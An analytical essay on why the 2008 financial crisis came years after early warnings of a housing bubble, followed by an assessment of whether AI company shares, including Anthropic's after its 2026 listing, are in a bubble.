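Dean Baker warned of an American housing bubble in August 2002. House prices peaked in 2006, US shares peaked in October 2007, and the banking system nearly collapsed in September 2008. These gaps are a good test of the theories about delay, because there is unusually detailed evidence of what informed people thought, how they could bet on their views, and in some cases what they did with their own money.

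### What the early warnings predicted

In *The Run-Up in Home Prices* (2002), Baker, an economist at a Washington think tank, compared house prices with rents. After inflation, prices had risen almost 30% since 1995, and rents just under 10%. He argued that cheap mortgages could not explain the gap, since mortgage rates after inflation were about the same as in 1993. He concluded that buyers were paying so much because they expected prices to keep rising. He forecast a fall of 11% to 22%, which would leave millions of families with little or no equity and put serious stress on the financial system. He expected price growth to slow in the following months and prices to fall some months after that.

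Instead, prices rose by about another 45%. In October 2003 Baker was still disputing a Harvard study that had found the market sound (*An Analysis of The Harvard Center's Case Against the Housing Bubble*, Baker 2003). Prices later fell by about 30% in three years, which took them roughly back to their level in August 2002, when he first wrote (1.45 × 0.70 = 1.015). Consumer prices had risen by nearly a fifth in the meantime, so houses were about 15% cheaper after inflation, which is within his range. He was right about the value of houses but about four years early. A family that sold its home on his advice, rented for seven years and bought back near the bottom would have paid about what it had sold for.

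The other well-known warnings came later or were less specific. At a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the BIS argued that debt and asset prices could rise dangerously even while inflation stayed low. Robert Shiller told Barron's in 2005 that housing felt like the stock market in the fall of 1999, just before the internet bubble burst.

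In a speech at Jackson Hole in August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was mainly concerned with how fund managers were paid (Rajan 2005, *The Greenspan Era*). They gained more from good results than they lost from bad ones, so they had reason to take risks that seldom go wrong but are disastrous when they do, such as guaranteeing other people's debts. They also had reason to copy each other, because managers are rarely blamed for losing money when everyone else does. Rajan doubted that banks could still supply cash to other firms in a crisis, since they had come to depend on the same markets as those firms. He put the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" higher than before, "albeit still small".

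| Warning | What it predicted | When | Further rise in US house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, August 2002 | House prices to fall by 11% to 22% | Starting within months | About 45% |
| Borio and White, August 2003 | Debt and asset prices could cause a crisis despite low inflation | No date | About a third |
| Shiller, 2005 | Housing resembled shares in the fall of 1999 | Soon, if the comparison held | About 10% |
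| Rajan, August 2005 | A small but increased chance of a financial collapse | No date | Less than 10% |

Rajan's warning was the closest to what happened in 2008, but he did not forecast a fall in house prices. Baker did, but he did not describe how lenders would stop funding the banks. An investor would have needed both warnings and the date of the crash, which neither man could supply.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied to Rajan the same day in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and new financial technology generally make the economy better off. Rajan could not refute this with data because, by his own account, nobody would know whether the danger was serious until a crisis tested the system.

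### Economists who saw no national bubble

In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen (2010) reviewed what economists wrote about house prices during the boom. They found a few pessimists, some optimists with good reputations, and a larger group who would not commit themselves.

The most cited optimistic paper, by Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai in 2005, objected to comparing prices directly with rents. An owner's yearly cost depends on more than the price of the house:

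rent = price × user cost

user cost = interest + property tax + maintenance + allowance for risk − tax relief − expected rise in price

Suppose the yearly cost of owning a house, before subtracting the expected price rise, is 9% of the house's value. If owners expect prices to rise by 4% a year, the user cost is 5% and the house is worth 20 times its yearly rent. If they expect 2%, the user cost is 7% and the house is worth only 14.3 times its yearly rent, or 29% less. A drop of two percentage points in the expected price rise therefore accounts for a fall about as large as the fall in house prices that followed.

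Himmelberg and his colleagues set each city's expected price rise at its average over the previous 25 years, rather than assuming that the boom would continue, and found that low interest rates could justify most prices at the end of 2004. Another optimistic study, by Margaret Hwang Smith and Gary Smith in 2006, compared houses with similar rented homes in ten areas and found only one area clearly overpriced. Others argued that American housing markets were too local for prices to fall across the whole country.

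Even the size of the boom was uncertain. Between early 1997 and early 2005, house prices after inflation rose 72% on one widely used index and 41% on another. Federal Reserve economists found that rents were unusually low relative to prices at the end of 2006, and thought prices might fall by 3% a year until mid-2012, or about 15% in total.

Some pessimists correctly predicted the crash but gave doubtful reasons for it. Paul Krugman argued in 2005 that bubbles form where builders cannot easily add houses, mainly near the coasts. Yet some of the most bubble-like booms and busts happened in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land. Gerardi and colleagues also point out that economists who had warned of a crash since 2002 had lost credibility by the time it came.

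They conclude that optimism about house prices was not unreasonable at the time. That is a fair defence of a family that bought a house to live in, but a weaker one of a bank with leverage of 30 to 1. If good economists could not agree whether houses were overpriced by a quarter or not at all, the bank had reason to borrow less.

### What mortgage traders did with their own homes

People inside the mortgage business may have known more than economists did. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking up the homes that mortgage insiders bought and sold for themselves. They took 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securities from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 equity analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

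If the managers knew a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. The table gives transactions per 100 homeowners. Purchases include second homes and moves to a more expensive house. Sales leave out people who bought another home within six months.

| | Purchases, 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | Sales, 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
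| Equity analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either of the other groups in all three years, although the difference was statistically significant only in 2005, and only compared with the analysts. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the boom was also larger, than in New York. Over the whole decade, the managers did worse on their property dealings than the other two groups.

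Bonuses may explain some of the buying. The managers' average income at purchase rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But during the bust, many of them sold the homes they had bought from 2004 to 2006, which suggests that they also expected the income to last. They sold slightly more homes than the others in 2007 and 2008, perhaps because some had lost their jobs.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere. A manager who bought a house in a rich suburb may also have had doubts about subprime loans to poor families. The averages don't rule out a few people who saw the problems clearly, but they make it hard to believe that most of Wall Street's mortgage staff knew of the problems and kept quiet. They also count against the idea that the managers were riding the bubble, because a house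 is expensive to sell quickly and the managers did not get out in time.

### A market without short sellers

A pessimist in 2003 had almost no good way to bet against house prices. Nobody can sell a house short, because a short seller has to return an identical asset and no two houses are identical. A pessimist could short housebuilders' shares, but those shares could rise while house prices fell, and the short seller faced the usual costs and margin calls. Shiller tried for years to create markets for trading house-price indexes, but too few people used them.

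The riskier mortgage bonds were also hard to sell short. Each issue was small, and its owners usually meant to keep it, so short sellers could find little to borrow. Banks began to offer credit default swaps on individual subprime bonds in 2005, and the industry agreed on a standard contract that June. In January 2006 a group of banks launched the ABX, an index based on swaps on 20 recent subprime bonds, with separate versions for different credit ratings. A new series followed every six months.

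The ABX was quoted as a price. At 100, a buyer of protection paid only the fixed yearly premium, while at 80 the buyer also paid 20 up front for every 100 of protection. Someone who bought protection when the index was at 97 and sold it at 65 therefore gained 32 per 100, less premiums, even if no bond had yet defaulted.

Before the ABX index, no public price reflected what pessimists thought of subprime loans. In the series launched in January 2007, the BBB-minus index, which covered the lowest investment-grade slices of subprime mortgage securities, lost about a third of its value by the end of February. Edward Miller's theory predicts such a fall when pessimists become able to trade, as the ABX allowed. But house prices had also been falling for some months, so the introduction of the index doesn't explain the whole decline.

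At first, the swaps may have prolonged the boom. Every buyer of protection needs a seller, and banks found they could package the premiums and sell them to investors as a new kind of CDO. Investors who wanted subprime bonds could then take on the same risk without anyone making another loan. As long as these investors were eager to sell protection, pessimists could buy a lot of it without driving up its price.

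### Burry's two-year wait

Michael Burry ran Scion Capital, a hedge fund that mostly bought undervalued shares. According to *Betting on the Blind Side* (Lewis, 2010), he identified a bubble in subprime mortgage bonds in 2004 and had to persuade banks to sell him swaps that would let him bet against them. He bought the first swaps from Deutsche Bank on 19 May 2005, $10 million on each of six bonds. He read the documents for many mortgage pools and picked the ones with the worst loans. He mostly wanted to bet against the BBB slices, which cost about 2% a year to insure and would be worthless after losses of about 7% on the pool.

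He had a rough date in mind. He expected borrowers from 2005 to start failing in 2007, when their low introductory rates ran out.

Suppose a fund has 100 in client money and buys protection on BBB slices at 2% a year. The table shows what the protection costs and what the fund earns if the slices become worthless.

| Protection bought | Premium each year | Years until premiums total 20 | Profit if the slices fail after two years | Profit if they fail after five years |
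|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 96 | 90 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 | 192 | 180 |
| 400 | 8 | 2½ | 384 | 360 |

Waiting three more years hardly reduces the profit. Over five years the premiums come to 10% of the amount insured, so the bet is worth making if the chance of complete failure is above about 10%. The bet is also much easier to hold than a short position in shares. An investor who sold the US market short on the day of Greenspan's 1996 speech would have lost more than the original stake by March 2000.

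Refinancing and client impatience limit how long a fund can hold such a position. When borrowers refinance, they repay the old loans, so the bond and the protection on it shrink. A pessimist who bought swaps on 2002 loans could have been right about housing and still collected nothing, because most of those borrowers refinanced before prices fell. Clients may also lose patience when the fund reports losses. If the going rate for new protection drops from 2% to 1.5% with four years left, a fund with 200 of swaps has to report a loss of about 4 (0.5% × 200 × 4) on top of the year's premium of 4, even though none of the mortgages has improved.

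The banks that had sold Burry the swaps also valued them each month, and he complained that the banks reported little or no gain even as the loans got worse. Scion lost about 18% in 2006, while US shares rose by more than 10%. Lewis notes that the fund had gained 242% in its first five years, while the S&P 500 fell. But Burry's clients had hired him to pick shares, and in November 2006, a year and a half after he first bought swaps, he was still explaining the trade to them in a document described in Market Folly's *Michael Burry & Scion Capital's Primer on Credit Default Swaps* (2010).

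When clients asked for their money back, he refused to release the part tied up in the swaps. Some clients, including his earliest backers, threatened to sue. If he had let them leave, he would have had to sell the swaps at the banks' prices shortly before the swaps paid off.

In 2007 the mortgage pools began to fail, as Michael Burry had expected. The banks' valuations moved sharply in his favour in the middle of the year. In an interview for WAMC's *How a Few Made Millions Betting Against the Market* (2010), Michael Lewis describes the banks sending Burry money daily as the bonds went bad. Burry's clients made more than $700 million, but many of them left anyway, and he closed the fund in 2008.

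### Paulson arrived later

John Paulson, a New York hedge fund manager, made far more from the same trade and waited less time. His analyst Paolo Pellegrini found that house prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, and by more than 7% a year over the next five years. According to a book quoted by Gerardi and colleagues, he calculated that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to trend. The growth rates alone imply a fall of about 24%, so he must also have thought that prices were already above trend in 2000.

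Gerardi and colleagues remark that this reasoning would earn "a zero on an undergraduate finance exam", because a price above its past trend does not have to fall back. Australia's housing market supports their objection, since the same reasoning would have favored selling there, yet house prices never had a comparable crash.

Paulson began buying protection in 2005 but opened a separate fund for the trade in mid-2006, around when house prices peaked. Its clients knew they were paying premiums for a bet on a collapse, so small monthly losses gave them no reason to leave. They could also check the trade against a public price, the ABX. The fund returned almost 600% in 2007, and Paulson's firm made about $15 billion in all. According to a headline in Fortune's *Michael Burry* collection, a hedge fund manager, evidently Paulson, gained $4 billion.

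The comparison suggests that the agreement with clients mattered as much as the analysis. Burry had better information about individual bonds and entered earlier, but he nearly lost the position because his clients had agreed to a different kind of investment.

### From missed payments to frozen funds

US house prices stopped rising in the middle of 2006, though the date varied by city. Across 20 large metropolitan areas, prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. The fall began slowly because most owners could wait to sell, but borrowers who had planned to refinance were soon in trouble.

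The first sign of trouble was early payment default, when a borrower misses one of the first few payments on a new loan. Lenders had often promised to buy such loans back from the banks that purchased them. Suppose a lender with capital of 100 has just sold loans worth 5,000. If 3% of the borrowers miss an early payment, the lender has to buy back loans worth 150, which is more than its capital. Many subprime lenders also depended on short-term credit from the same banks, which cut them off when the buyback demands came in. Ownit Mortgage Solutions closed in December 2006, and New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007.

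Losses then reached the funds that owned the bonds. In June and July 2007, two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns collapsed after their lenders asked for more collateral. Rating agencies downgraded hundreds of subprime bonds in the same period. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value some of their American mortgage securities.

That announcement alarmed people who had never intended to own subprime debt. Investors in commercial paper backed by mortgages and other loans could not easily find out which loans backed it, and they could get their money back within weeks by not buying more when it matured. The US market for this paper shrank by about a third between August and the end of the year. Banks had promised to support many of the companies that issued it, so they had to find the money themselves. The banks began to hoard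 cash, and the rate they charged each other for three-month loans jumped.

### Why shares kept rising

The S&P 500 rose by more than a fifth between the middle of 2006 and its peak on 9 October 2007, two months after the August freeze. This was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because the known losses were small. The Lehman analysts' worst case for subprime pools implied losses of about $220 billion, while all US shares were worth roughly $18 trillion. An investor who expected only bondholders to bear the losses had reason to mark shares down by little more than 1%.

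Most companies were still making good profits, and many earned a large part of them abroad. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, had said in March 2007 that the subprime trouble seemed likely to be contained. When the Fed cut interest rates by half a percentage point in September, investors could reasonably think it would rescue the economy, as it had after earlier scares. But shares in the large banks had stopped rising early in the year.

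The investors therefore mainly misjudged leverage and short-term funding. They could estimate how many mortgages would fail, but they could not see how much the banks had borrowed against those mortgages, or how quickly the banks' lenders could withdraw their money. In October the banks began to report large losses, and some took assets from their off-balance-sheet companies back onto their own books. A US recession began in December.

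### The week of Lehman Brothers

In March 2008, Bear Stearns's cash reserve fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days as clients withdrew money and repo lenders refused to renew their loans, sometimes even against good collateral. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm that weekend with help from the Federal Reserve, which also began lending directly to other investment banks.

Share prices then rose by about 12% in two months. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a scare that fails to end a bubble can similarly restore confidence. But lenders also had a simpler reason to relax. They had just seen the government save an investment bank's creditors.

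On 15 September Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and this time the government did not pay its lenders. The next day the Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the Reserve Primary Fund, a large money-market fund, announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar. Lehman's debt made up just over 1% of the fund's assets. Yet investors pulled about $300 billion out of similar funds within about a week, because each withdrawal made it less likely that those who stayed would be repaid in full. These funds were major buyers of commercial paper, so ordinary companies also found it hard to borrow. By March 2009 the S&P 500 was 57% below its peak.

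Lehman's failure, AIG's rescue and the Reserve Primary Fund's loss came so close together that nobody can isolate the effect of each. As in August 2007, lenders did not know which banks would bear the losses, but now they could no longer assume a rescue.

### How large was the run on repo?

*Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, by Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick, is the best-known account of the panic and argues that it was a new form of bank run. In 2007 and 2008, lenders in the repo market demanded larger haircuts, which forced borrowers to find cash, just as depositors' withdrawals force a bank to find cash in a traditional run.

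Gorton and Metrick measured lenders' doubts about the banks by the gap between the rate on three-month loans between banks and the expected overnight rate. The gap was about 0.1 percentage points before August 2007 and peaked at more than 3.5 points in October 2008. When it rose, repo lenders asked for more interest and larger haircuts, even on bonds unrelated to housing. In their data, the average haircut on securitised bonds rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly half the bonds' value in late 2008. Gorton and Metrick conclude that the US banking system was in effect insolvent.

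Critics accept that some lenders ran but dispute the scale. ICMA, a trade association for debt markets, objects to the calibration of Gorton and Metrick's model. It has an interest in the matter, because its members use repo heavily and, as it notes, the paper encouraged proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts. But academic researchers have raised similar doubts. Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov examined the repo loans that money-market funds and similar lenders made to dealers. Loans against private securitised bonds fell almost to nothing, but the drop was only $182 billion, much less than the fall in asset-backed commercial paper. Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker found that haircuts in another large part of the repo market barely moved, and that Lehman's lenders withdrew instead of demanding larger ones.

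These findings partly concern different lenders. Gorton and Metrick measured haircuts on trades between financial firms, which probably had less reason to trust each other than a money-market fund had to trust its largest customers. The critics have better evidence on total lending, since haircuts show the terms of loans but not their number. But $182 billion was more than the five big investment banks' combined equity at leverage of 30 to 1, and the funding losses were concentrated in a few of them. The run on repo can explain why Bear Stearns and Lehman failed when they did, but it cannot by itself explain a panic that also spread through commercial paper, money-market funds and lending between banks.

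### Two delays with different causes

From 2002 to 2006, most informed people were not convinced that there was a national housing bubble. Economists disagreed, and mortgage traders were buying second homes. Until 2005, anyone who did expect a crash had no practical way to sell houses or subprime bonds short. This fits theories of disagreement and limited short selling better than Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which informed investors could end the bubble together but each waits for the others to sell.

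Some people did ride the boom, planning to get out before it ended. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, and he clearly expected the easy credit to end. In laboratory experiments that Gerardi and colleagues cite, even experienced traders typically overestimated how long they had before prices turned, which suggests how such a plan goes wrong. But Prince was describing what he felt one bank had to do late in a lending boom, so his remark is weak evidence of what most people believed about houses in 2004.

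An explanation based on beliefs is also incomplete. Foote, Gerardi and Willen admit in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that economists cannot say where people's optimism about house prices came from.

The two years between the peak in house prices and the panic had more to do with the terms of the debts than with impatient clients or public events. A homeowner could put off selling for years, and a subprime borrower could keep up payments until the low introductory rate ended. A buyer of commercial paper could decline to renew the loan within weeks, and a repo lender could do so the next morning. Losses therefore built up slowly among homeowners before they reached lenders who could quickly withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny's theory describes Burry's trouble with his clients well, but his fund was too small to stop the boom even if the clients had been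 patient. The idea that a public event makes investors pull out at the same time fits August 2007 and September 2008 better than it fits the housing market, where no single announcement ended the boom.

### The danger of learning from the winners

The university that hosted Burry's talk *Missteps to Mayhem* (2011) introduced him as the first financial analyst to predict the crisis. But Baker had published his warning almost three years before Burry bought his first swap. Baker had no fund that made a fortune, and no famous book covers the investors who bet against housing in 2003 and gave up.

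Books and films about the few investors who predicted the crash make it look easier to time than it was. Burry's bet depended on contracts that banks had only just started to sell, loans that would come due before his clients could force him out, and banks that could still pay when he won. Even with equally good analysis of the loans, he would have lost if house prices had risen for two more years. Many of the 2005 borrowers could have refinanced, and his swaps would have expired worthless even if the crash that followed had been worse.

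Their later results are a better test of skill than one big win. One of Paulson's largest funds lost about half its value in 2011, when he bet on an American recovery. Burry has made many predictions since, including those behind his bets against AI companies, and a fair judgement would count all of them.

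## Are AI companies overvalued?

The share prices of different AI companies depend on very different things. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter early in 2026. Nvidia already earns large profits, and so do the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. AI model developers' revenue is growing fast, but they lose money. Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter and lost slightly more than that.

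Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution, with bubbles in some areas. They most suspect bubbles among model developers that are not yet listed, software firms with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They base this judgement on other people's evidence, since their paper proposes tests but does not run them.

### Profits that depend on customers' spending

In October 2026 Nvidia's shares cost about 18 times the profit that analysts expected over the next year. The S&P 500 cost 19.0 times expected profit, close to its ten-year average of 19.1. These figures come from the updated version of *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025), which contrasts Nvidia with Cisco, a maker of network equipment whose shares sold for far higher multiples of profit before the crash of 2000.

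A share can look cheap at the top of a boom because profits are temporarily high. If a share costs 180 and the company earns 10 per share, the price is 18 times profit. If customers cut their orders and profit drops to 5 per share, the same price is 36 times profit. Nvidia got 92% of its revenue from data centres in the quarter above, so it depends heavily on how much a few customers keep spending. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest about $732.5 billion in 2026, 78% more than in 2025, though some of that was unrelated to AI.

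Harris Kupperman, a hedge fund manager, published a simple way to calculate how much revenue such spending has to bring in:

yearly revenue needed = (spending ÷ years the equipment lasts + spending × required return) ÷ gross margin

Kupperman assumed that the equipment lasts ten years on average, that investors want 20% a year, and that 25% of revenue is left after running costs. Landoni and Wang applied these assumptions to the planned $732.5 billion and found that it would require $879 billion a year in revenue. Using estimates from Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI, they got only $261 billion. Kupperman's formula gives $293 billion if the required return is 10% and the margin is 50%. Keeping his return and margin but assuming the equipment lasts five years gives almost $1.2 trillion. The answer therefore depends mostly on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

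If the spending turned out to be wasted, the hyperscalers' shares would fall less than their suppliers'. The four companies were worth a total of $10.7 trillion in March 2026, according to figures in *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026). Losing their entire 2026 investment would cost them about 7% of that, while Nvidia would lose the orders that produce most of its revenue.

### What Anthropic's share price assumes

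Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. They were priced at $83 and closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 3 December the price was $121.04, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). With the roughly 18 billion shares implied by the first-day valuation, the company was then worth about $2.2 trillion.

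*Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, valued Anthropic that day at $1.57 trillion, or $118.86 a share, which implies a smaller count of about 13 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees. It is better for this purpose because the people who receive those shares will also have a claim on future profits.

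Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year, Anthropic pays no dividends for ten years, and its shares then sell for 20 times its yearly profit, a little more than the S&P 500 costs now. The revenue it needs in ten years is

value today × 1.10¹⁰ ÷ (20 × profit margin)

The company would have to be worth $5.65 trillion in ten years, so it would have to earn about $283 billion a year. If it kept 25% of its revenue as profit after tax, it would need revenue of $1.13 trillion, about 1.6 times Amazon's 2025 revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue would therefore have to grow by about 32% a year for ten years, and its after-tax profit margin would have to rise from slightly below zero to 25%.

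The table turns the calculation round and shows what the company would be worth today under different assumptions.

| Revenue growth a year for ten years | Revenue in ten years | Value today if the margin is 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.4 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 25% | $0.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 30% | $0.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
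| 35% | $1.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 40% | $2.0 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $5.3 trillion |

Cutting growth from 30% to 25% removes about a third of the value, and cutting the margin from 25% to 20% removes a fifth. The calculation optimistically assumes that Anthropic will issue no more shares. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, the company would need 22% more profit to give today's buyers the same return. But the calculation also leaves out the cash Anthropic has just raised, about $107 billion, or 5% of its value.

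Much depends on how quickly growth slows. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If it rose by 47% in each of the next four quarters, it would reach about $318 billion a year, and growth of 15% a year would then be enough. But the two quarterly figures are also consistent with a growth rate that keeps shrinking by two-thirds every quarter, in which case revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year.

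Uncertainty about growth also raises the company's value, as Pastor and Veronesi argue. With a margin of 25%, the company is worth $1.8 trillion if growth is certain to be 30%. If growth is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, it is worth the average of $0.8 trillion and $3.8 trillion, or $2.3 trillion, slightly more than the actual price. Buyers would then be paying a fair price for shares with an even chance of losing more than 60% once the growth rate became clear.

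### The case for a bubble

The best evidence for a bubble is how much profit growth investors already expect. Owen Lamont, a fund manager at Acadian, calculated that since 1985 analysts had on average predicted 13% yearly growth in S&P 500 profits, while actual growth was closer to 7%. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts' long-term forecast reached 20.2% in June 2026, above the 18.6% of 2000. Over five years, growth of 20.2% a year would multiply profits by 2.5, while growth of 7% would multiply them by 1.4, leaving them 44% below the forecast.

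These forecasts also explain why common measures of value disagree. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the market's price at 41 times its average profit over the previous ten years, close to the 44 of December 1999 and far above the long-run average of 17. Yet the price was only 19 times the next year's expected profit, because analysts expected profits to be more than twice their ten-year average. Anyone who calls shares reasonably priced on next year's profit is relying on that forecast. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly says that valuations of AI-related firms depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

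If investors are wrong about AI, most of them would be affected, because a few companies make up so much of the market's value. The "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) were worth about $20.5 trillion in March 2026, roughly a third of the S&P 500. If their shares fell by 40% and nothing else changed, the whole index would lose about 13%.

Companies have also been selling shares on a scale that Greenwood and colleagues would regard as a warning. The three largest stock-market listings in history took place between June and November 2026. SpaceX raised about $75 billion, the chipmaker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion and Anthropic raised $81 billion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several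 of these companies supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, so they may gain from its growth even if they paid too much for the shares. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of the shares' value than a pension fund's would be.

Few of Anthropic's shares are available to trade. It sold 980 million in the listing, about 5% of the total, and Reuters cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30% of those by the end of the year. Edward Miller's theory of disagreement predicts a high price when so few shares are available to buy or borrow. The price has also been unstable, falling as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closing at $121.04 six trading days later. With a 25% margin, that rise is like raising the growth forecast for the next ten years from 26% a year to 32%.

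GMO (2026), an investment firm known for avoiding expensive shares, argues more broadly that great inventions lead to great bubbles. It lists railways, electricity, radio and the internet, but includes no inventions that didn't have a bubble. GMO also stands to gain from the argument, because clients have more reason to hire a cautious manager when they fear a crash.

### The case against

Many of the companies at the centre of the boom are profitable, unlike the internet companies of 1999. Landoni and Wang also found that the S&P 500 without the large technology companies was even more expensive on some measures, so enthusiasm for AI cannot be the only reason shares are so expensive. Low required returns across the whole market would also raise share prices, but owners of AI shares would still lose money if those required returns rose.

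Anthropic's revenue from customers is growing far faster than the 32% a year in the calculation above. The technology is also still improving quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that the leading models and AI agents continue to become more capable, but it still counts the valuation of risky assets as a weakness in the financial system.

But a better model does not always bring in more money. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target. According to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), in the Chinese daily 每日经济新闻, people familiar with the company blamed a lukewarm response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. If customers can easily switch between developers, competition could keep margins low even while the technology transforms other industries. In the table above, a developer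 with 30% growth and a 15% margin is worth less than half as much as one with the same growth and a 35% margin.

Banks are prominent on this side of the debate. In October 2025 Goldman Sachs argued that the market was not yet in a bubble. A year later it and Morgan Stanley led the banks that shared a $550 million fee for selling Anthropic's shares. JPMorgan predicted about $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and also helps to finance data centres. However, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, used the word "exuberance" in May 2026 and compared the mood to 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007, so banks do not always express the opinions that suit their interests. Central banks have less to gain from share prices, but critics blame them much more for missing a crisis than for raising a false alarm.

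### What statistical tests have found

The economists Basele, Phillips and Shi applied the standard test for explosive prices to the Nasdaq index and the Magnificent Seven in 2025 and found explosive behaviour. Two later studies argue, for different reasons, that this test gives too many alarms.

Sarkar and Wells point out that many older tests for bubbles assume constant volatility, although AI shares have become much more volatile at times. They examined 12 companies using a test that allows volatility to change. For 2022 to 2026, their test signalled a bubble in six of the companies, while an older test signalled one in 11. Their test dated the start of a bubble in TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, to September 2025, and in Alphabet and the memory-chip maker Micron to October 2025. All three were still under way when the data ended in spring 2026. The test found no bubble in the Nasdaq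 index since 2020.

The test uses only share prices, so it cannot distinguish a bubble from a justified rise in expected profits. It can also find only one bubble per share. It found one in Nvidia's shares from November 2023 to September 2024, although one of the paper's charts shows January to August 2024. But the shares reached $147 in November 2024, eight times their price in early 2023, and the company was worth $4.5 trillion by March 2026. In this test, a bubble "collapses" when the price stops accelerating, so shareholders may have lost nothing.

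*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with no bubble, in which a new technology first speeds up the growth of dividends and then fades. The standard test signals a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to the price-to-dividend ratio. The paper then uses data from 2006 to 2019 to predict the Nasdaq from patents, productivity and investment in information technology. From 2020 to 2025 the actual index averaged about 17% below the prediction, and the difference between the two showed no explosive growth.

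The prediction relies on spending that a bubble could have caused. In Chen and colleagues' equation, a 20% rise in information-technology investment raises the predicted index by about 48%, whether or not the investment earns a profit. A boom in data centres would therefore make share prices look justified. They accept that their method could miss a bubble for this reason, and treat their result as a limit on what remains unexplained. Their data also end in December 2025, before some of the largest gains.

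Both studies found explosive growth in Tesla's share price in 2020 and 2021, before the AI boom. They disagree about Alphabet and Nvidia, where the signs of explosive growth disappear once Chen and colleagues account for each company's revenue and research spending. The result therefore depends on how a test accounts for a company's fundamentals, which is another example of Fama's joint hypothesis problem.

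The rule from *Bubbles for Fama* is simpler to apply. At the end of 2025, the PHLX Semiconductor index, the main index of chip shares, was up about 70% in two years, which was too little to meet the rule. By September 2026 its two-year gain was roughly 150%, while the S&P 500 had gained less than 50%, so the chip index met the rule. Four-fifths of the US industries with a run-up that large went on to crash. Three of the study's other warning signs were present in 2026: heavy share issuance, an expensive market and an accelerating price.

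This is a rough check, because the study's sample was small and the chip index does not match any of its industries. It also applies more to chipmakers than to Anthropic, which had no public share price until November. When Guo (2026) asked Robin Greenwood about AI in January for *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Greenwood himself was cautious. He said his team had hoped to find "some amazing marker of a bubble" but had found no single reliable one.

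### Warnings since 2023

People have called AI shares a bubble since the year after ChatGPT appeared. The table compares the Nasdaq index at the time of six such warnings with its peak of about 27,600 in October 2026 and its level on 4 December. It leaves out dividends.

| Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Change to the October 2026 peak | Change to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Hartnett, Bank of America, May 2023 | 12,700 | +118% | +91% |
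| Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of GMO, March 2024 | 16,000 | +72% | +51% |
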